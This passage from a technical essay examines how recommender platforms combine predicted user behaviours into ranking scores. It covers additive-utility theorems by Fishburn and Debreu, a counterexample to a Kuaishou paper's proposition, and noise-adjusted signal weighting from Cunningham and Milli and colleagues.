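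This person would rather be healthy than ill whether rich or poor, and rather rich than poor whether healthy or ill. So it isn't enough for each outcome to be consistently good or bad. The order of the four states is also the same whether the top value is 5 or 3. A sum can therefore rank results correctly when they are certain and still get the gambles wrong. (Whether a sum can reproduce an ordering of certain results is a separate and easier question.)

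Keeney and Sicherman's software for helping people set out their preferences suggests another way to run the test. They ask what chance of getting the best result on everything, with the worst on everything otherwise, would be exactly as good as having one thing at its best and everything else at its worst. For the healthy and wealthy person, health alone is as good as a 40% chance of having both, because its utility is 2 and the utility of having both is 5. Wealth alone is as good as a 20% chance. These answers add up to 60%, whereas for an additive utility they would add up to 100%, as they do when the utility of having both is 3.

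Few people who build scoring systems run such a test. In an earlier paper, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Fishburn observed that most procedures for rating people and products depend on independence for their validity, often implicitly.

### Predicting the combination

Predicting "liked and shared" directly, as a separate outcome, fixes the error. With weights of 1 on a like, 2 on a share and −1 on doing both, the flood warning scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.38 and the joke scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.30. Both scores are now exact, and the formula is still a weighted sum.

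The platform's logs already record which users both liked and shared a post, so a model can learn to predict that combination just as it learns to predict clicks. Twitter's 2023 formula similarly had a separate term for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

Combinations of outcomes are hard for a model to learn because they are rarer than the individual outcomes. At KuaiRand's rates, a million video showings would include about 900 shares, so at most 900 examples of a like and a share together. Combinations of three or four outcomes would be rarer still, leaving very little data to learn from.

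A designer needs to include only the combinations of outcomes that interact. Fishburn extended his theorem to sums over chosen groups of outcomes. A person's expected utility can be written as such a sum if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same joint probabilities within each group. If likes interact only with shares, and clicks only with long views, then ten outcomes need twelve terms instead of 1,023. Allowing every pair to interact, but no larger group, takes 55 terms.

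Adding combinations makes the weights harder to read. The utility in the like-and-share example also equals

P(share) + P(like or share)

The flood warning then scores 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38 and the joke 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, the same as before. One version gives a like a weight of 1 and "liked and shared" a weight of −1, while the other has only positive weights and no separate term for a like. So a negative weight on a combination doesn't mean the user dislikes it. Grabisch and Labreuche make the same point about sums over overlapping groups, where part of one term can move into another without changing the total, so the individual terms have no fixed meaning.

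With enough combinations of outcomes as terms, a weighted sum can represent any utility over a finite set of yes-or-no outcomes. More generally, Shoham states that any utility function can be rebuilt by adding up yes-or-no factors, but the number of factors needed ranges from roughly the logarithm of the number of possible states to roughly that number itself. Ten outcomes have 1,024 possible combinations, so the sum could need anywhere from about ten terms to about a thousand. Because the result depends on choosing enough outcomes, it gives no reason to think that a platform with a fixed list of ten can find ten weights that work.

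### Outcomes that come in stages

Some lists of outcomes need no changes because certain combinations are impossible. Suppose a shop's customers must open a product's page to buy the product. A customer can then only ignore the product, open the page and leave, or open the page and buy. If these are worth 0, −0.1 and 5, weights of −0.1 on opening the page and 5.1 on buying give the exact expected utility. Two weights would also be enough for any other values.

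Fishburn's condition always holds when a customer must open the page to buy. The chance that a customer opens the page and leaves without buying is P(open) − P(buy), so the separate probabilities determine the whole lottery. The same holds for longer chains in which each step requires the one before.

In the example's chain, the weight on opening the page is the value of a visit without a purchase, which may well be negative even if visits are good for customers on average. The weight on buying is how much better a visit with a purchase is than a visit without one.

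Watch time fits the same pattern because, skipping aside, viewers must watch the first minute of a video to reach the second. Most published formulas treat time more crudely. X's formula and the leaked TikTok formula both count the hundredth second as much as the first, which is exact only if utility rises linearly with time.

Suppose instead that a minute of a video is worth 6 to the user, two minutes are worth 8, and leaving at once is worth 0. The user is certain to watch the first video for one minute, but is equally likely to leave the second at once or watch it for two minutes. The expected time is one minute for both, but the expected utility is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. Applying the utility curve to the expected time would wrongly give both videos 6.

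The solution is to predict the expected utility of watch time instead of the expected watch time. The platform can convert each logged watch time into its utility and train the model to predict the average utility. It can also predict the chance that the user will reach each of several points in the video. Here, reaching one minute has a weight of 6, and reaching two minutes has a weight of 2, the extra value of the second minute. The first video scores 6, and the second scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Kuaishou's "long view" outcome is a coarse version of the second method that uses a single point.

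Ratings work the same way. Xu and colleagues subtract a shopper's reference point from each rating and pass the difference through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, so each further step up or down matters less. Suppose a shopper's reference point is three stars and the curve isn't rescaled. A product they are sure to give four stars has an expected utility of about 0.76, while a product with an even chance of three or five stars has an expected utility of about 0.48. Both average four stars, so a system that predicted only the average rating would treat them as equal.

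### Which weights, and which outcomes

Even if a user's utility is additive, the argument shows only that suitable weights exist, not what they are. In the earlier example with three posts, the lurid headline came last when a report had a weight of −100 and first when the weight was −20. Either weight could be correct, depending on whether the user finds whatever leads them to report a post a hundred times or twenty times as bad as a click is good. An engineer can't defend −100 over −20 by pointing out that expected utility is linear, because both formulas are linear.

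Finding the weights takes evidence about what the user values. Keeney and Sicherman ask people to say when two options are equally good, then solve the resulting equations for the weights. Logs of clicks and shares don't contain those answers. With n outcomes, the method needs n answers from each person, and a platform has many users who may value the same outcome differently.

The premise that utility depends only on the listed outcomes is probably the least realistic. People regret some of what they click on, and some posts leave them with false beliefs. If the formula has no term for regret, two posts with the same predicted clicks and shares get the same score, even if people regret only one of them.

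Suppose a click adds 1 to a user's utility and regretting it subtracts 4. The lurid headline has a 40% chance of a click and the repair guide a 10% chance, so a ranking by clicks alone puts the headline first. But if 30% of the people who click on the headline regret it, against 2% for the guide, each click on the headline is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 on average. The headline's expected utility is −0.08 and the guide's is about 0.09. In the ranking by clicks alone, a lower weight on clicks would shrink both scores without changing their order, and a negative weight would reverse the order, but only by treating every click as harmful.

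Including predicted survey answers in the sum can account for regret, but it works less well for false beliefs. A reader who believes a false story has no reason to report being misled and may say the post was worth their time.

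## Which utilities can be written as a sum of transformed predictions

A score doesn't have to equal a user's expected utility to rank posts well. It only has to put them in the same order. Formulas other than the weighted sum can do this too, and the common ones pass each prediction through a curve of its own before adding:

score = h1(o1) + h2(o2) + ... + hn(on)

Each h is an increasing function, such as a logarithm, and its output is a *transformed prediction*. For an outcome that users dislike, such as a report, o can stand for the chance that it doesn't happen. A weighted sum with positive weights is the special case in which every h is linear.

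No formula of this kind can give different scores to two posts with identical predictions, like the flood warning and the joke in the earlier example. But if the predictions contain enough information to calculate the user's expected utility, when can a sum of transformed predictions rank posts in the right order?

### Changes that leave the order alone

Applying an increasing function to the whole score doesn't change the ranking. The lurid headline, the repair guide and the friend's photo scored 0.20, 0.35 and 0.24. Squaring those scores gives 0.04, 0.12 and 0.06, so the guide still comes first and the headline last.

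This holds only if the system does nothing with the scores except sort them. X takes a quarter off the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow. A score of 0.36 for such a post drops to 0.27, which ranks it below a post scoring 0.30 from an account the user follows. If X squared both scores before applying the discount, the final scores would be 0.097 and 0.09, and the first post would rank higher.

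Ranking by a product of predictions is also equivalent to ranking by a sum of their logarithms. For example, the logarithm of P(like) × P(share) is log P(like) + log P(share), and taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking because it is an increasing function. If a prediction is raised to a power before multiplying, that power becomes the weight on its logarithm. Zero has no logarithm, so systems usually add a small constant to each prediction or set a minimum.

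A product of predicted probabilities can rank posts differently from a weighted sum. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a share, while another has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.25% chance of a share. With weights of 1 for likes and 20 for shares, the weighted sum ranks the first post higher, by 0.22 to 0.15. The product ranks the second post higher, by 0.00025 to 0.0002, because the second post's chance of a share is 2.5 times the first's, while its chance of a like is half the first's.

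Cao and colleagues list the weighted sum, the weighted sum of logarithms and the product of powers as typical formulas in earlier research. Each is either a sum of transformed predictions or an increasing function of such a sum. Other transformations make the sum behave differently. For example, steep exponentials make it act almost like a maximum.

A weighted sum fixes the trade-off rate between any two predictions. If each prediction is first transformed by its own curve, the rate between likes and shares becomes the slope of the like curve divided by the slope of the share curve, so it can change with how likely the user is to like or share the post. It still can't depend on any third prediction, because changing that prediction doesn't affect either slope.

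### Kuaishou's claim that curves are always enough

Cao and colleagues claim that this family covers every reasonable ranking formula. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns any function f that increases with each of its predictions. It states that there are always increasing functions g and h1, ..., hn such that

f(o1, ..., on) = g(h1(o1) + ... + hn(on))

Because g doesn't affect the order, xMTF omits it and learns only the curves. If the proposition were true, a platform could in principle match any user's utility this way, as long as more of each outcome was always better.

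The proposition is false, and a utility with three predictions is enough to show it. Let c be the chance that a user clicks on a video, s the chance that they are satisfied if they click, and h the chance that they share it. Suppose a satisfied click and a share are equally good for the user, so that

U = c·s + h

This utility increases with all three predictions, as the proposition requires. Now compare two videos that have the same value of s:

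| | c | h | U when s = 0.2 | U when s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Video B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Video A is better when s is 0.2 for both videos, but video B is better when s is 0.1 for both. A sum of separate terms gives both videos the same amount for s, so that term can't affect which one ranks higher. If the sum ranks A first in one case, it must also rank A first in the other. Giving each user their own curves doesn't help, because one user can see both pairs in the same feed.

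The reversal happens because the trade-off rate between clicks and shares depends on a third prediction, s. Ten extra percentage points of click probability are worth two points of share probability when s is 0.2, but only one when s is 0.1. In a sum of transformed predictions, the trade-off rate between two predictions can't depend on a third.

The proof of the proposition relies on a theorem by David Sprecher. The sound part of the theorem is that there are increasing functions h1 and h2 for which h1(x) + h2(y) is different for every pair (x, y). One way to construct them is to interleave the digits of x and y. For the pair (0.37, 0.52), h1 turns 0.37 into 0.3070 and h2 turns 0.52 into 0.0502. Their sum, 0.3572, contains the digits of both numbers. Any formula that scores a pair can then be written as g(h1(x) + h2(y)), where g recovers x and y from the sum and returns the formula's score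 for them.

But a function that works as a lookup table needn't be increasing. If the formula is x + y, then g must return 0.89 for the pair (0.37, 0.52), whose code is 0.3572, but only 0.40 for the pair (0.40, 0), whose code is larger, at 0.4000.

Cao and colleagues argue that g is increasing by using a further claim in their version of the theorem, that neither x nor y ever falls as the code rises. No code can have this property, because the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must have different codes, and moving from the pair with the smaller code to the pair with the larger one lowers either x or y. They give no other reason in the proof why g should be increasing.

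A platform can avoid the problem in this example by changing what it predicts. If a model predicts the chance that the user will both click and be satisfied, which is c·s, then U is a weighted sum of two predictions, each with a weight of 1. Likewise, in the earlier example of regret, a weight of 1 on "clicked" and −4 on "clicked and regretted it" gives the exact utility.

### The condition that does work

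Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) established when a sum of curves can represent a user's preferences. The theorem uses a condition called preferential independence. For any group of predictions, the user's ranking of posts that differ only in that group must not depend on the values of the predictions they share.

Suppose utility varies continuously with the predictions, each prediction can take any value in a range, and at least three of them matter to the user. Then a sum of transformed predictions can reproduce the user's order if and only if every group of predictions is preferentially independent of the rest. Any other such sum that gives the same order is the original multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

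U = c·s + h cannot be written as a sum of transformed predictions, because when videos have the same s but different c and h, their order depends on the value of s. A designer could look for such cases by asking users, or by checking whether the rate at which users trade one outcome for another changes with a third outcome.

This requirement is weaker than the one Fishburn found for gambles over outcomes, so a utility can meet it without meeting his. Fishburn showed when utility is exactly additive over what the user actually does, whereas Debreu's theorem, applied here, shows when a sum can reproduce the order of posts described by their predictions.

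With only two predictions, independence isn't enough. It then requires little more than that a higher x is always better, whatever y is, and the reverse. The user's preferences must also satisfy *double cancellation*, which is easiest to see through a utility that violates it. Suppose U = x² + x·y, and write each post as a pair (x, y):

- (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0) both have a utility of 0.04.
- (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3) both have a utility of 0.18.

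If a sum h(x) + k(y) ranks posts in the same order, it must give equal scores to the posts in each pair:

h(0.1) + k(0.3) = h(0.2) + k(0)

h(0.2) + k(0.7) = h(0.3) + k(0.3)

Adding these equations and cancelling h(0.2) and k(0.3), which appear on both sides, leaves

h(0.1) + k(0.7) = h(0.3) + k(0)

So if utility were a sum of two curves, one in x and one in y, (0.1, 0.7) and (0.3, 0) would be equally good. Their utilities are 0.08 and 0.09, so no pair of curves can reproduce this user's order, even though more of x or y is always better. Double cancellation requires that whenever two comparisons like the earlier ones hold, the conclusion drawn from them also holds, both for "equally good" and for "at least as good as".

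The condition has a geometric meaning. Suppose we plot posts with x across and y up, and draw curves through posts that are equally good. If utility can be written as a sum of transformed predictions, stretching the two axes unevenly can turn these curves into parallel straight lines. Together with the vertical and horizontal grid lines, they form three families of parallel lines. Debreu built his paper on a result about when this is possible, which G. Thomsen first proved under stronger smoothness assumptions.

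Some utilities with an interaction do pass. Consider

U = a·x + b·y + c·x·y

where a, b and c are now constants and c isn't zero. Multiplying U by c and adding a·b gives a product:

c·U + a·b = (b + c·x)(a + c·y)

If both factors are positive for every possible x and y, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a positive c, ranking by log(b + c·x) + log(a + c·y) gives the same order as ranking by U. For a negative c, each logarithm needs a minus sign. The factors are positive exactly when increasing either x or y always increases the user's utility.

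In the like-and-share utility from the previous section, a like alone is worth 1 and a share is worth 2, with or without a like. If liking and sharing are independent for each post, the expected utility is x + 2y − x·y, where x is the chance of a like and y the chance of a share. That equals 2 − (2 − x)(1 − y), so the score −log(2 − x) − log(1 − y), a sum of transformed predictions, ranks posts correctly whenever y is below 1. No weighted sum of x and y can do that for all posts. If the dependence between liking and sharing varies from post to post, x and y no longer determine the expected utility, so no sum of transformed predictions can rank all posts correctly either.

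The theorem applies to predictions that can take any value in a range, but not to yes-or-no signals, such as whether the user follows the author. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* examines mixtures of the two, where independence alone guarantees a sum only if at least three components vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another. With two such components, the preferences must also satisfy the equal-utility version of double cancellation. With fewer than two, both conditions together may not be enough.

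Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proved that, outside trivial cases, a sum representing continuous preferences must itself be continuous. Discontinuous codes, like the interleaved digits, therefore can't make it possible to write a continuous utility as a sum if it fails Debreu's condition.

### How much the curves added at Kuaishou

The error in the proposition means that xMTF searches a smaller set of formulas than Cao and colleagues believed. It doesn't invalidate their experiments, which still show how much a platform can gain by replacing weights with curves.

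xMTF learns a curve for each prediction in two stages. A neural network takes the prediction and information about the user and returns a number q. The outer stage then changes q to q(1 + a·q). Reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find settings that lead to more watch time later, chooses only the value of a for each prediction. The network trains to reproduce the order that the adjusted scores produced, and the process repeats. In the simulator, trial and error therefore had to set only six numbers for each request, although the curves themselves could take many shapes.

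The simulated users came from the KuaiRand dataset. They watched recommended videos and left when their satisfaction ran out, and each method had 20 trials. The table shows average watch time per session in seconds for the earlier methods, each with two formulas:

| Method of setting the weights | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, same weights for everyone | 897.5 | 931.2 |
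| TD3, personalised | 1,088.7 | 1,129.1 |
| BatchRL-MTF, personalised | 1,137.3 | 1,185.4 |
| MR-MPL, personalised | 1,145.3 | 1,189.6 |
| TSCAC, personalised | 1,153.3 | 1,194.7 |

CEM searches for one good set of weights, while the other four use reinforcement learning to choose weights for each user and request. xMTF reached 1,279.7 seconds.

Using logarithms added 34 to 48 seconds in every row, or about 4%. This is the clearest evidence about the formula's shape, because the method stays the same and only the formula changes. Personalising the weighted sum added 191 to 256 seconds, or 21% to 29%, but those gains also include the effect of switching from a simple search to reinforcement learning.

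xMTF added another 85 seconds to the best earlier result, but this gain also has more than one cause. Its curves are more flexible than logarithms, they differ between users, and it trains in a different way. Cao and colleagues didn't test a learned curve shared by all users, which would have separated the first two.

Flexible curves also needed the right training. Watch time fell to 1,092.8 seconds without the reinforcement-learning stage and to 1,106.3 without the neural network, both worse than the best personalised weighted sum. Training also penalises xMTF whenever a higher prediction produces a lower output. Without that penalty, watch time fell to 732.8 seconds, well below even the weighted sum with the same weights for everyone. Watch time was 1,103.1 seconds when training used only the penalty, and the best result came from giving the penalty 40% of the weight.

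The relative gains from personalisation and shape differed between the simulator and the live tests. In the simulator, moving from CEM to TD3 with a weighted sum raised watch time by 21%, about twice the 11% gained by moving from the best personalised weighted sum to xMTF. On the live platform, Kuaishou first replaced CEM with TD3, which raised daily watch time by 0.414%. It then replaced TD3 with UNEX-RL, a system that used a personalised weighted sum, and daily watch time rose by a further 0.556%. Replacing UNEX-RL with xMTF produced the 0.83% gain mentioned earlier, about twice the gain from the move to TD3.

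The live tests ran at different times and against different baselines, so they don't measure the two effects precisely, but they still give reason to doubt the simulator's finding that personalisation matters most. In the week-long test of xMTF, users also posted 2.4% more comments and shared 2.2% more, while likes and follows showed no clear change.

xMTF trains to increase watch time, so its gains don't show that the curves resemble any user's utility.

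### Other learned formulas

Several later systems change the combining formula in other ways. *UMRE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also from Kuaishou, is designed to guarantee that each curve is increasing, which xMTF only encourages through its penalty. In UMRE, a neural network produces a function that is always positive, and the transformed prediction is the area under that function from zero up to the original prediction. This area always grows as the prediction increases.

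However, the curve in UMRE also depends on the video's features. The guarantee therefore holds when the prediction changes for a single video, but not between videos, so a video with a higher predicted chance of a like can receive a lower transformed value. Because of this dependence, UMRE is not one of the sums that Debreu's theorem describes. The features also give the formula new information about each video. In tests on KuaiRand, UMRE was scored on how near the top of the list it placed the videos that users had liked, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.31 with all its features, 0.23 when the curves did not use user features, and 0.13 when they used neither user nor video features. Much of its advantage may come from predicting behaviour better, and less from the shape of the curves.

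SaFRO ranks the results of video searches on Kuaishou. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, keep a fixed curve and personalise the weights for each user and query:

score = w1·log(1 + o1) + ... + wn·log(1 + on)

Adding 1 inside the logarithm makes the curve nearly straight for small probabilities. A prediction of 10% becomes about 9.5%, and even at a probability of 1 the slope is half the slope at zero. When the predicted actions are rare, the total is almost a weighted sum of the predictions themselves. A logarithm without the added 1 is much more curved, so an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%.

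The more important change in SaFRO is its objective, which adds a measure of satisfaction to a measure of engagement and penalises irrelevant results. The satisfaction measure is zero if the user immediately searches again for something related. Otherwise it gives equal weight to how soon the user makes another search, compared with their usual habits, and whether they search again the next day. Treating an immediate related search as a sign of failure is sensible, but the rest of the satisfaction measure is closer to retention than to user utility, because someone who found what they needed may have no reason to search again the next day.

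Alibaba's *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to an existing formula for product search, which is a sum of logarithms with the same weights for everyone. The new term is λ·log(p), where λ is a constant and p is a personalised weighted sum of 17 predictions. These include the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase after a click and the chance that a purchase exceeds various amounts.

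The new term contains several predictions inside one logarithm, so the score is generally no longer a sum of separate curves. Suppose a prediction x has its own logarithm in the old formula and shares the new term equally with another prediction, y. If the two logarithms have equal weights, the score ranks items in the same order as log(x) + log(x + y), which is the logarithm of x² + x·y, the utility that failed double cancellation. DCEO can therefore represent some preferences that xMTF can't, although its designers chose the form for stability and ease of use.

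To choose the weights in p, DCEO trains a model to estimate how much a shopper's spending over four days would rise if the average p of the items they saw rose by 5%. It then searches for weights that maximize this estimated effect. The final version had an estimated effect of 5.3%, compared with 2.2% for a version that sought to maximize predicted spending instead. These estimates come from logs of past behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences between shoppers could bias them. The live test compared DCEO with a conventional prediction of sales, which multiplies the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase after a click and the expected value of the purchase.

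The most flexible formula comes from Kuaishou's live-stream shopping service. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to combine the predictions without requiring a separate term for each. One part of the network compares the predictions with each other, another (a gate) adjusts how much each one counts, and a third is an ordinary linear formula. The system trains directly on how often it ranks an item the user acted on above one they didn't, measured separately for five actions and then added, so a perfect total would be 5.

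In this test, changing the training goal lowered the score much more than removing any one part of the formula. The full system scored 3.752. Removing the part that compares predictions lowered the score by 0.003, as did removing the linear part, and removing the gate lowered it by 0.016. Training the same network to predict each action separately, instead of to rank, lowered it by 0.084.

The table gives the live results for all five systems:

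| Source | Form of the score | Compared with | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Learned curve for each prediction and user | Personalised weighted sum | Watch time +0.83% over 7 days |
| Xu and colleagues (UMRE) | Learned curves and weights that also depend on the video | Preset formula | Likes +5.5%, follows +2.7%, forwards +5.0%, comments +6.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed logarithms, personalised weights | Reinforcement learning for engagement | Repeated searches −0.32%, watch time +0.61% over two months |
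| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed logarithms plus the logarithm of a personalised weighted sum | Conventional sales prediction | Sales value +0.36%, clicks +0.36%, purchases +0.12% over 41 days |
| Xia and colleagues | Neural network with a linear part | Network trained to predict each action | Purchases +2.6%, comments +3.0%, watch time +0.29% over 5 days |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the services, baselines and measures all differ. They are also weak evidence about the effect of the curves' shape alone, because other things changed too. UMRE added features of the video, SaFRO and DCEO changed the objective, and Xia and colleagues changed the training method. The test of xMTF comes closest to comparing curves with weights, but its curves were personalised and its training method was also new.

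Designers who learn the formula from data still have to decide how much each outcome is worth, but they make that decision when they set the training goal. Xia and colleagues give all five actions equal weight in training. UMRE trains on a weighted total of what users did, and it raises an action's weight when the model gets worse at ranking that action, regardless of how much the action is worth to users.

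DCEO shows most clearly how much the goal matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to increase clicks over four days, it put 99.9% of the weight in p on the chance of a click. That share fell to 53% when the goal was the number of purchases, and to 40% when it was the amount spent. The share also varied with the number of days of spending DCEO counted. It was 33% for one day and 40% for four, but higher, at 42%, for three, as the trade publication PPC Land pointed out.

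## Weights as an estimate of a user value nobody observes

DCEO's weights changed with its training goal because its 17 predictions served as evidence of something else, such as how much a shopper would later spend. A feed's formula can be read in a similar way. A like is evidence that the post was worth seeing, even if the like itself is worth nothing to the user, and the score estimates the post's value from all such evidence.

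In the expected-utility argument, by contrast, the weight on an outcome is what that outcome is worth to the user. X's weight of −234 for a report makes more sense as a measure of how bad a post tends to be when people report it, since reporting takes the user only a few taps. Reading weights as evidence also avoids assuming that utility depends only on the listed outcomes. But the right weights then depend on how each outcome relates to value and to the other outcomes, and someone has to measure or assume those relationships.

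### The best estimate from two signals

Cunningham works out the weights for a platform that wants to maximise retention. His target, r, is an item's "retentiveness", which is how much seeing the item contributes to the user's long-run retention. Nobody observes r directly, but the platform has two signals, predicted engagement (e) and predicted quality (q). One example of q is a classifier's estimate of whether a headline is accurate.

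Suppose all three have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρe and ρq be the correlations of e and q with the target, and let γ be the correlation between e and q. The best weights, a and b, leave an error, r − a·e − b·q, that has no correlation with either signal. If some correlation remained, changing a weight would shrink the error. This gives two equations:

ρe = a + γ·b

ρq = γ·a + b

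Their solution is

a = (ρe − γ·ρq) / (1 − γ²)

b = (ρq − γ·ρe) / (1 − γ²)

Now suppose that r, e and q are *jointly normal*, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. An error that is uncorrelated with the signals is then also independent of them, so it averages zero for every combination of e and q. The weighted sum is therefore exactly the expected value of r given the two signals:

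E[r | e, q] = a·e + b·q

No curve or neural network could get a smaller average squared error from the same two signals than the weighted sum does. The same is true for any number of jointly normal signals.

The table shows the weights when engagement has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and quality has a correlation of 0.1.

| Correlation between the signals | Weight on engagement | Weight on quality | Correlation of the score with the target |
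|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| +0.3 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

Quality has the same positive correlation with the target in every row, but its weight is negative in the last row. With these numbers, the weight is negative when the correlation between the signals exceeds 0.2.

An outcome can get a negative weight even if it is a good sign on its own. Suppose videos that attract many clicks are slightly better than average, mostly because they also attract long views. Among videos with the same chance of a long view, the ones with more clicks have more viewers who click and soon leave, so extra clicks are a bad sign once the formula includes long views. A negative weight therefore doesn't show that the outcome is bad for users, or even that it is more common on bad posts.

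An outcome's weight also depends on which other outcomes are in the formula. Quality would have a weight of 0.10 on its own, but 0.27 alongside an engagement signal that has a correlation of −0.3 with it. Quality adds the most in that case because it helps identify good posts that engagement misses. In the last row, dropping quality would barely change the score's correlation with the target.

Experiments on live users can show whether a weight should be positive or negative. In Cunningham's model, adding a small weight on quality to an engagement ranking raises retention when ρq > γ·ρe, where ρq and ρe are the correlations of quality and engagement with retention, and γ is the correlation between quality and engagement. If γ is −0.3 and ρe is 0.5, the threshold is −0.15, so quality could have a slightly negative correlation with retention and still warrant a positive weight. A successful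 experiment therefore justifies the weight, but it doesn't show that higher-quality posts retain users better on average.

Real predictions aren't jointly normal, because probabilities can't fall below zero and, for a rare outcome, most predictions are close to zero while a few are far above it. The formula then gives only the best *linear* estimate, meaning the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error, and this can rank posts badly. Suppose a third of posts have a predicted engagement of 1, a third 2 and a third 3, and their average values to the user are 1, 4 and 3. The best-fitting straight line slopes upward, so it ranks the posts with a predicted engagement of 3 first, even though those with 2 are more valuable on average.

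There is some evidence of such a bend. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper from a workshop with staff of seven platforms, cite an internal Facebook analysis of posts with very high reach. Users called these posts "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often, especially in the top 1% or 2%. Reach isn't the same as predicted engagement, but a ranking also picks from the top of its range, where a bend would do the most damage. (Cunningham's separate suggestion that preferences are roughly linear over small changes concerns a company's totals, not this estimate.)

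### Faithful signals and noisy ones

The rule for the best weights that Milli and colleagues give in *Choosing the Right Weights*, mentioned earlier, comes from a model of two creators who compete for one user's attention. Each creator offers one item, and one item is more valuable to the user than the other. For each behaviour, such as a click or a like, the platform's prediction has four parts:

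prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias is the user's tendency to perform a behaviour more or less often than the item's value warrants. Noise is the error from training on limited data, and effort is whatever the creator does to attract that behaviour. The platform ranks the items by a weighted sum of the predictions, and the user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first.

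A behaviour's *value-faithfulness*, F, is the average gap between its predictions for the better and the worse item, leaving effort aside. If s² is the variance of its noise, the chance of the right order rises with

(w1·F1 + w2·F2 + ...) / √(w1²·s1² + w2²·s2² + ...)

This gives the rule that the best weight on each behaviour is proportional to F/s².

Suppose "love" reactions have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a noise variance of 9, while both are 1 for clicks. The best weights are 1/3 for loves and 1 for clicks, so clicks get three times the weight even though loves have three times the value-faithfulness. Ranking with these weights puts the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 78% for weights proportional to value-faithfulness alone (3 and 1) and 76% for either behaviour by itself.

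The weights in this model are never negative, whereas Cunningham's can be. This is partly because the model assumes independent noise, and partly because when a behaviour is more common on the worse item, Milli and colleagues count the absence of that behaviour (for example, not clicking) instead. X's errors for different outcomes may well be correlated, since they come from one network. The calculation would then have to include those correlations, and some weights could be negative.

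The model also lets creators respond to the weights. Each can make any behaviour more likely, with a penalty that rises with the square of the effort and is higher for behaviours that are hard to manipulate. In equilibrium, both creators put in the same effort, so it cancels out and the better item comes first as often as it would without manipulation. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easy each behaviour is to manipulate.

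The wasted effort still harms creators. They do best when the weights discourage manipulation, which is a reason to give more weight to behaviours that closely reflect value and are hard to fake. Creators waste more effort when predictions are moderately noisy than when they are extremely noisy or extremely accurate. With extreme noise, effort hardly changes who wins, and with extreme accuracy, the better item is too far ahead for effort to matter.

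The result for users assumes that both creators find behaviours equally hard to manipulate and that their effort doesn't change the items' value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the result would fail if effort improved the items. It could also fail if one creator could manipulate a behaviour more easily than the other. Cunningham describes such a case, in which honest publishers choose their most clickable headlines from the true ones and dishonest publishers choose from any they can invent. The most clickable headlines are then disproportionately false, which gives a platform reason to reduce the weight on clicks for its users' sake.

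### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their weights on a Facebook dataset of about 70 million web links, each with at least 100 public shares. The dataset included reaction counts for groups of users defined by age, gender and political leaning. The test used links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for about 90% of all link views.

Facebook offered six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. The researchers assumed that a love reaction meant the user had received one unit of value, and they valued each of the other reactions at its correlation with love. To get a link's total value, they multiplied each of its reactions by that reaction's value and added the results. To estimate noise, they repeatedly resampled the links and measured how much each predicted reaction rate varied.

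They then compared three sets of weights: value-faithfulness divided by noise variance, value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own weights, which were 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction. They estimated the first two from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links.

The weights that accounted for noise produced the most total value. They put the most weight on the love and wow reactions, whereas the weights based on value-faithfulness alone favoured love and like. The top-ranked links under the noise-adjusted weights also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality websites, according to a measure built from expert ratings.

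The test can't show that user value is linear, because its measure of value is a weighted sum of reactions. Without noise, the weights based on value-faithfulness alone would have come close to reproducing that measure, so their worse performance shows how much noise can matter. Some of the noise may be specific to this dataset, since Facebook added random errors to the counts to protect privacy. The test was also easier than real ranking in one respect, because it estimated reaction rates from the same month as the links it ranked.

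The results on misinformation and website quality are more informative because neither measure uses reactions. They suggest that the weights had a useful effect, though users don't necessarily value links from reputable websites.

### Finding something to aim at

To calculate these weights, a platform needs a target it can observe at least some of the time. A method called anchoring uses one behaviour with a known relationship to value to work out what other behaviours indicate about value. Treating a love reaction as one unit of value is a simple version of this. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden variable and applies anchoring on Twitter, using data from millions of users.

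Suppose users press "show less" on 4% of the posts they don't want and never on posts they do want. If they press it on 1% of the posts they click and 0.2% of the posts they share, then 25% of the clicked posts and 5% of the shared posts were unwanted. A share is therefore much better evidence of value than a click, and the platform has learned this without surveying users.

The calculation assumes that clicking on an unwanted post doesn't change the chance that the user presses "show less". If clickbait annoys people into pressing it, the method overstates how many clicked posts were unwanted. The 4% is also an assumption, and the behavioural data can't confirm it. Milli, Belli and Hardt accept that designers must first decide what they value, and evaluated their Twitter model by judging how well it captured that idea of value.

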